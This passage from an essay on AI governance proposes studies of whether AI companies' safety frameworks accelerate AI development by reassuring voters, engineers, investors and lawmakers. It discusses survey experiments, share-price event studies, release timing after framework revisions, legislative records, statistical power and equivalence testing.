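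Three of the twelve companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed policies by August 2024. Most of the others followed within a few months of each other, because the Seoul commitments gave them the same deadline. There are 220 ways to choose three companies from twelve, so a permutation test comparing the early adopters with the rest could give a p-value as low as 0.005. But the test assumes that any three companies were equally likely to go first. The three that did were among the leading developers, and would have differed from Naver and Cohere even if no company had written a framework.

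Zhu's study shows how easily a small sample can be mistaken for a large one. Of the eight revisions that companies explained without publishing a marked-up text, three were explained in prose and five in an itemized list. The prose explanations did not identify 70% of the changes, and the lists did not identify 61%. There are 56 ways to choose three revisions from eight, and seven of them give a difference at least that big, so the p-value is 0.13. Treating all 392 changes as independent gives 0.10. In an earlier round of coding, that method gave 0.041, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance and could have been reported as a finding.

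Comparing companies that adopt a safety framework with rivals that don't can mislead, even with many companies, because the framework can affect the rivals too. Suppose a framework helps one company hire ten engineers from a rival. The adopter gains ten and the rival loses ten, so the comparison shows a difference of twenty, although the industry has gained nobody. Now suppose the framework reassures investors about AI in general, and both companies release their next model a month earlier. The comparison shows no difference, although the whole industry has sped up. The second mistake matters more here, because critics fear that standards will provide this general reassurance.

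Comparing companies is therefore unlikely to settle the question. Studying the people whom frameworks are supposed to influence is more promising, because there are only a dozen adopters but thousands of engineers, customers and officials, and millions of voters.

### Measuring the pace of AI

A study also needs a way to measure speed, and several measures already exist. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) has a release calendar and capability estimates for 785 model versions from 64 developers. Most of the data come from Artificial Analysis, which runs every widely available model through the same tests. Because Artificial Analysis rescales its overall index whenever it revises the tests, the paper estimates each model's capability from all the separate test results instead. The records start in April 2024, seven months after Anthropic published its first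 policy, so they don't cover the period before the earliest adopters had policies.

METR's figures go back further. They measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish with a given probability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) used METR's data on 32 models released between February 2019 and November 2025. Only ten of these were OpenAI's GPT models, which is a short series for detecting a change in trend after a safety framework was introduced. Epoch AI's database is much larger. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) used 2,100 of its entries, covering 1962 to 2024, but many lacked basic facts such as the model's size.

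*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) may be the most useful source for this question. It puts models that took different tests on a common scale, then compares those trained with about the same amount of computing power. If later models do better with the same computing power, developers have found better methods. Legitimacy could speed development by reassuring investors, who would pay for more computing power, or by reassuring recruits, who would come up with better methods, and this comparison should help distinguish the two effects.

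All these sources depend heavily on models that companies have made public or described, so a company that withholds a model from customers and uses it to build the next one would seem to be slowing down.

### Five feasible studies

Nobody appears to have done any of the studies below on AI frameworks, but researchers have tried most of the methods on related questions.

| Study | Result that would support the worry | Result that would count against it |
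|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | People who read about frameworks become less keen on a strict law | Their support holds steady or rises |
| Choices of job or supplier | Frameworks bring engineers and customers into AI from elsewhere | Frameworks only move them between AI companies, or attract nobody |
| Share prices | Chipmakers' shares rise when an AI company announces a framework | Only the company's own shares rise, or none do |
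| Releases and safety spending | After a company tightens its rules, models come sooner and safety spending doesn't rise | Models come later and safety spending rises |
| Legislative records | Lawmakers drop a strict bill they had favored, and cite frameworks | Lawmakers cite frameworks as a reason to require as much or more |

### Asking voters

The survey experiment is the easiest to run because Malhotra and colleagues published the exact wording of theirs. They based each voluntary program on what companies were already doing. For example, big drinks companies used about 10% recycled plastic, so a promise of 30% counted as modest and 70% as demanding.

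In an AI version of this experiment, one group could read about a modest promise to publish danger thresholds, and another about a demanding promise to stop development when protections fall short. A comparison group should read an unrelated text of the same length. The survey should then ask about two laws, one that makes safety frameworks compulsory and one that bans training more powerful models, because reading about frameworks may raise support for the first and lower it for the second. It could also ask everyone again a month later, since an effect that fades within a week won't stop a law from passing.

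Such a survey has to be large. Suppose 60% of people support a law, and reading about frameworks lowers that to 55%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance cutoff, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Detecting a drop from 60% to 55% would take about 1,530 people per group, and detecting a drop half as big would take about 6,100. The starting level matters much less. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, voters preferred required reviews of AI models to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and detecting a drop from 65% to 60% would take about 1,470 per group.

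The sample size also affects how much we can learn from the result. With 1,530 people per group, the chance of a significant drop is 80% if the effect is real and 2.5% if it isn't, so finding one would favor a real effect by a likelihood ratio of 32. Finding no significant drop would favor no effect by a ratio of nearly 5. With 200 people per group, the chance of detecting the same effect is only about 17%, so finding no significant drop would be very weak evidence against it, with a ratio of just 1.2.

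Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed plenty of people, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries, but didn't test whether hearing about companies' existing promises changes what people want.

A smaller experiment suggests that people told nothing about safeguards may be a poor comparison group. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine working at a technology company whose best AI model had feelings. Some read that the company had safeguards to reduce the model's suffering, some read that it had none, and some read nothing about safeguards. Among members of the public, 60% of those who read that there were no safeguards chose one of the two answers at one end of the scale, compared with 34% of those who read nothing about safeguards and 30% of those who read that safeguards existed. People who read nothing about safeguards may have assumed that the company had taken precautions.

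Voters may make the same assumption about dangerous AI. If so, reading about frameworks would do little to change their views, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that frameworks don't reassure anyone. Adding a fourth group that is told companies have no such rules would show how much of the public's calm depends on the assumption.

### Asking engineers and customers

The size of any effect on recruitment is uncertain, but it could be large. *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements* describes two field experiments in online labor marketplaces. The researcher recruited people for short jobs, told some of them about the employer's social responsibility, and recorded the pay each person would accept. In one experiment, the workers who were told this asked for 44% less. In the other, the average effect was small, but the best workers gave up the extra pay they would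 normally have demanded. But a short online job is very different from a career at Anthropic, and someone deciding on a career has more time to check whether the message is true.

An experiment on AI engineers could borrow its format from *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), which asked researchers for the smallest salary they would accept for an imaginary job identical to their own but with more research funding. The survey also asked what they would pay for something familiar, high-speed home internet, to correct for people who overstate or understate what things are worth to them. The experiment could ask engineers for the smallest salary they would accept from an imaginary AI company, randomly assigned a strict safety framework, a loose one or none.

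The survey would need to offer a good job outside AI as a further choice, so that researchers could distinguish engineers who would be new to the industry from those who would only switch companies. Researchers should also sample engineers who have never applied to an AI company, since they are the people a framework would have to attract.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records of real purchases from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. About 60% of the accounts had used at least two models, so many of these customers could switch easily. If a company's share of use rose after it published a safety framework while total use kept to its trend, the framework would have shifted customers between companies without adding new ones. But programming was the largest single use on OpenRouter, and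 hospitals and banks may care more about safety than programmers do.

### Watching share prices

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a jump when a company announces a framework could show that they found it reassuring. Researchers can measure this with an event study, in which they subtract the movement expected from the market as a whole and treat the rest as a reaction to the news. The method suits companies that trade on a stock exchange. Anthropic began trading only on 19 November 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), after all the framework revisions described earlier.

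A rise in a company's own shares when it publishes a safety framework would be ambiguous, since investors might expect it to take customers from its rivals. Chipmakers' shares would be more informative. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared the market's response to two Chinese models. DeepSeek R1 appeared in January 2025 with reports that it had been very cheap to train, and Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% because investors thought AI companies might need fewer chips. Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026 at an ordinary price, and Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%, while those of the rival Chinese developer Zhipu fell 35.1%. Nvidia's share price is therefore a rough measure of how much AI development investors expect. If safety frameworks speed up the industry by reassuring investors, Nvidia's shares should rise when the frameworks are published.

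Taboga's study also shows several ways such estimates can go wrong. The market took several days to react to DeepSeek R1 but reacted to Kimi K3 at once, so the estimated effect depends on the dates chosen. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and the second also included renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga warns that the price falls can't be treated even as upper limits on the effect of the releases, because other news might have pushed prices up.

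The effects of framework announcements would be no easier to isolate, because the announcements often coincide with other policy news. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) built daily measures of how much the financial news covered various AI risks. The peaks it examined came mostly from policy developments, including the EU's AI Act, presidential orders, state laws and companies' voluntary safety commitments.

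Random movement in the share price may be enough to make this test unworkable. If Nvidia's shares typically move 2.5% a day for unrelated reasons, the average reaction to twelve announcements would have to be about 2% for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It seems very unlikely that publishing a policy document would change Nvidia's value by that much. Failing to find an effect would therefore be very weak evidence that there was none, although a statistically significant result would be impressive.

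### Following releases after a revision

Companies have revised their frameworks more often than they have adopted them. In nine of Zhu's twelve pairs of framework versions, most changes to existing commitments weakened them. The changes were mostly stricter in the other three, which were Meta's second version, Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, and a small xAI revision in late 2025. A researcher could compare how quickly each company released models before and after its revisions, and check whether the pace changed differently after the three stricter revisions than after the nine looser ones.

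There are again 220 ways to choose three revisions from twelve, so a permutation test could in principle produce strong evidence. But four of the twelve revisions are xAI's, and one of those contained only one significant change, so there are effectively fewer than twelve independent cases.

Counting changes can also mislead. Meta strengthened 13 commitments and weakened 11, but one of the 11 was its rule for high-risk models, which changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." For a study of speed, that change probably matters more than the other 23 together. Anthropic's 2024 revision is also hard to classify, because different passages support different conclusions about whether its original promise to pause survived. Zhu counts the promise as weakened because the new text referred to acting "promptly to reduce interim risk" and allowed temporary substitutes for missing safeguards.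 But version 2.2 still required a pause in training if a new model matched one whose required security wasn't ready.

Researchers can't rely on the companies' own summaries of changes to their frameworks. By Zhu's stricter standard, these summaries fail to identify 64% of significant changes, and they omit more weakenings than strengthenings. A study based on them would therefore make frameworks look stricter than they are. Zhu's classifications also need checking, since language models did much of the coding and Zhu was the only person who reviewed it.

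A study would have to measure effects over both short and long periods. If stricter rules slow a company down, the delay should show up in the next release or two. If the rules attract money for data centers, the acceleration might take a year or more to appear. A study that stopped after six months would therefore be biased toward finding that frameworks slow companies. A longer study would overlap with the next revision of the framework, since companies can revise them often; Anthropic published four revisions between April and July 2026.

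The share of computing power that a company uses for safety work would help explain any change in how fast it releases models. A company that releases models faster while using the same share for testing has probably become more efficient or more confident. If the share falls, risk compensation becomes a more likely explanation. Companies publish very little about this, although OpenAI's estimate of how much computing power its monitoring uses shows that they can calculate such figures. Regulators or outside evaluators could request the figures confidentially and publish only the trends.

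### Reading the legislative record

Paul Christiano's support for frameworks depended on whether they made regulation easier. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he expected that companies' published policies would give outsiders something specific to debate and to use in pressing companies to improve. Hearings, floor speeches, committee reports and amendments would show whether lawmakers use the policies this way.

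A researcher could collect every mention of a framework or voluntary code and have two people independently classify whether the lawmaker cited it as a reason to pass no law, a reason to pass a weaker one, a model for what the law should require, or an example of a promise that companies broke. The classifiers shouldn't know how the lawmaker voted. The results would be most useful for bills that went beyond the frameworks of the time, such as California's SB 1047, because Siméon Campos and other critics expect frameworks to displace that kind of bill.

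A senator's mention of a safety framework is weak evidence that it persuaded them to oppose a bill, because senators who would have opposed the bill anyway may cite the framework as a polite excuse. Suppose those senators cite frameworks in 30% of their speeches, and senators whom frameworks persuaded cite them in 60%. A single citation then favors persuasion by a likelihood ratio of only 2. A lawmaker who sponsored a strict bill and withdrew it after learning that companies had adopted a framework would be much stronger evidence. The best evidence against the worry that standards speed AI development would be a lawmaker who had doubted that AI companies could do safety tests, read in a framework that they already did, and voted to require them.

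The public record also leaves out bills that nobody introduced. If frameworks persuade officials that the problem is under control, the main effect may be that no debate takes place. Interviews with legislative staff about drafts they abandoned would provide some of the missing evidence, though people do not always accurately report why they abandoned something.

### How small is small enough?

Several of these studies would probably find no significant effect. Supporters of frameworks would need equivalence testing to show that such a result settles the question. In such a test, the researcher decides before collecting data how large an effect would have to be to matter, and can call the effect negligible only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

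A natural place to set the limit is the break-even point, which is 25% growth in activity for frameworks that remove 20% of the harm. A study that estimated 5% growth, with an interval from −8% to 18%, would rule out growth that large. But if frameworks do nothing about half of the danger and remove 20% of the rest, the limit is only 11%, and the same study would be inconclusive. Similarly, the Melbourne study of naloxone training, whose interval reached a 20% rise in injecting, would rule out a 25% rise but not an 11% rise.

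For the survey experiment, the limit has to be in points of public support, and the conversion takes several guesses. Suppose that without frameworks a strict law would have a 10% chance of passing, and that it would halve AI activity. On average, then, activity would be 5% lower than with no chance of a law. Now suppose frameworks destroy that chance completely. They still do good on balance if they remove more than 5% of the harm from each unit of activity, since

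break-even cut in harm = chance of the law × cut in activity it would have made

If a strict law had a 40% chance of passing, frameworks would have to remove 20% of the harm. Critics and supporters could agree on this formula and still disagree about frameworks, because they disagree about how likely a strict law was to pass, but they would at least know the source of their disagreement.

Showing that an effect is small also takes a large sample. If support starts at 60% and the true effect is zero, a study needs about 1,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than 5 points. To have the same chance of ruling out a fall of more than 2 points, it needs about 7,400 per group.

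Nobody knows how much danger frameworks remove, so nobody can say for certain how much extra activity would cancel out their benefit. Researchers can still publish the largest increase in activity that their data allow, which readers can compare with their own estimates of the danger removed. For example, if a study ruled out an increase above 10%, frameworks would do more good than harm as long as they removed more than about 9% of the harm per unit of activity. A reader who thinks they remove half of it could stop worrying about extra activity, though not about losing time to prepare. A much more precise study would be needed to reassure someone who thinks they remove almost nothing.
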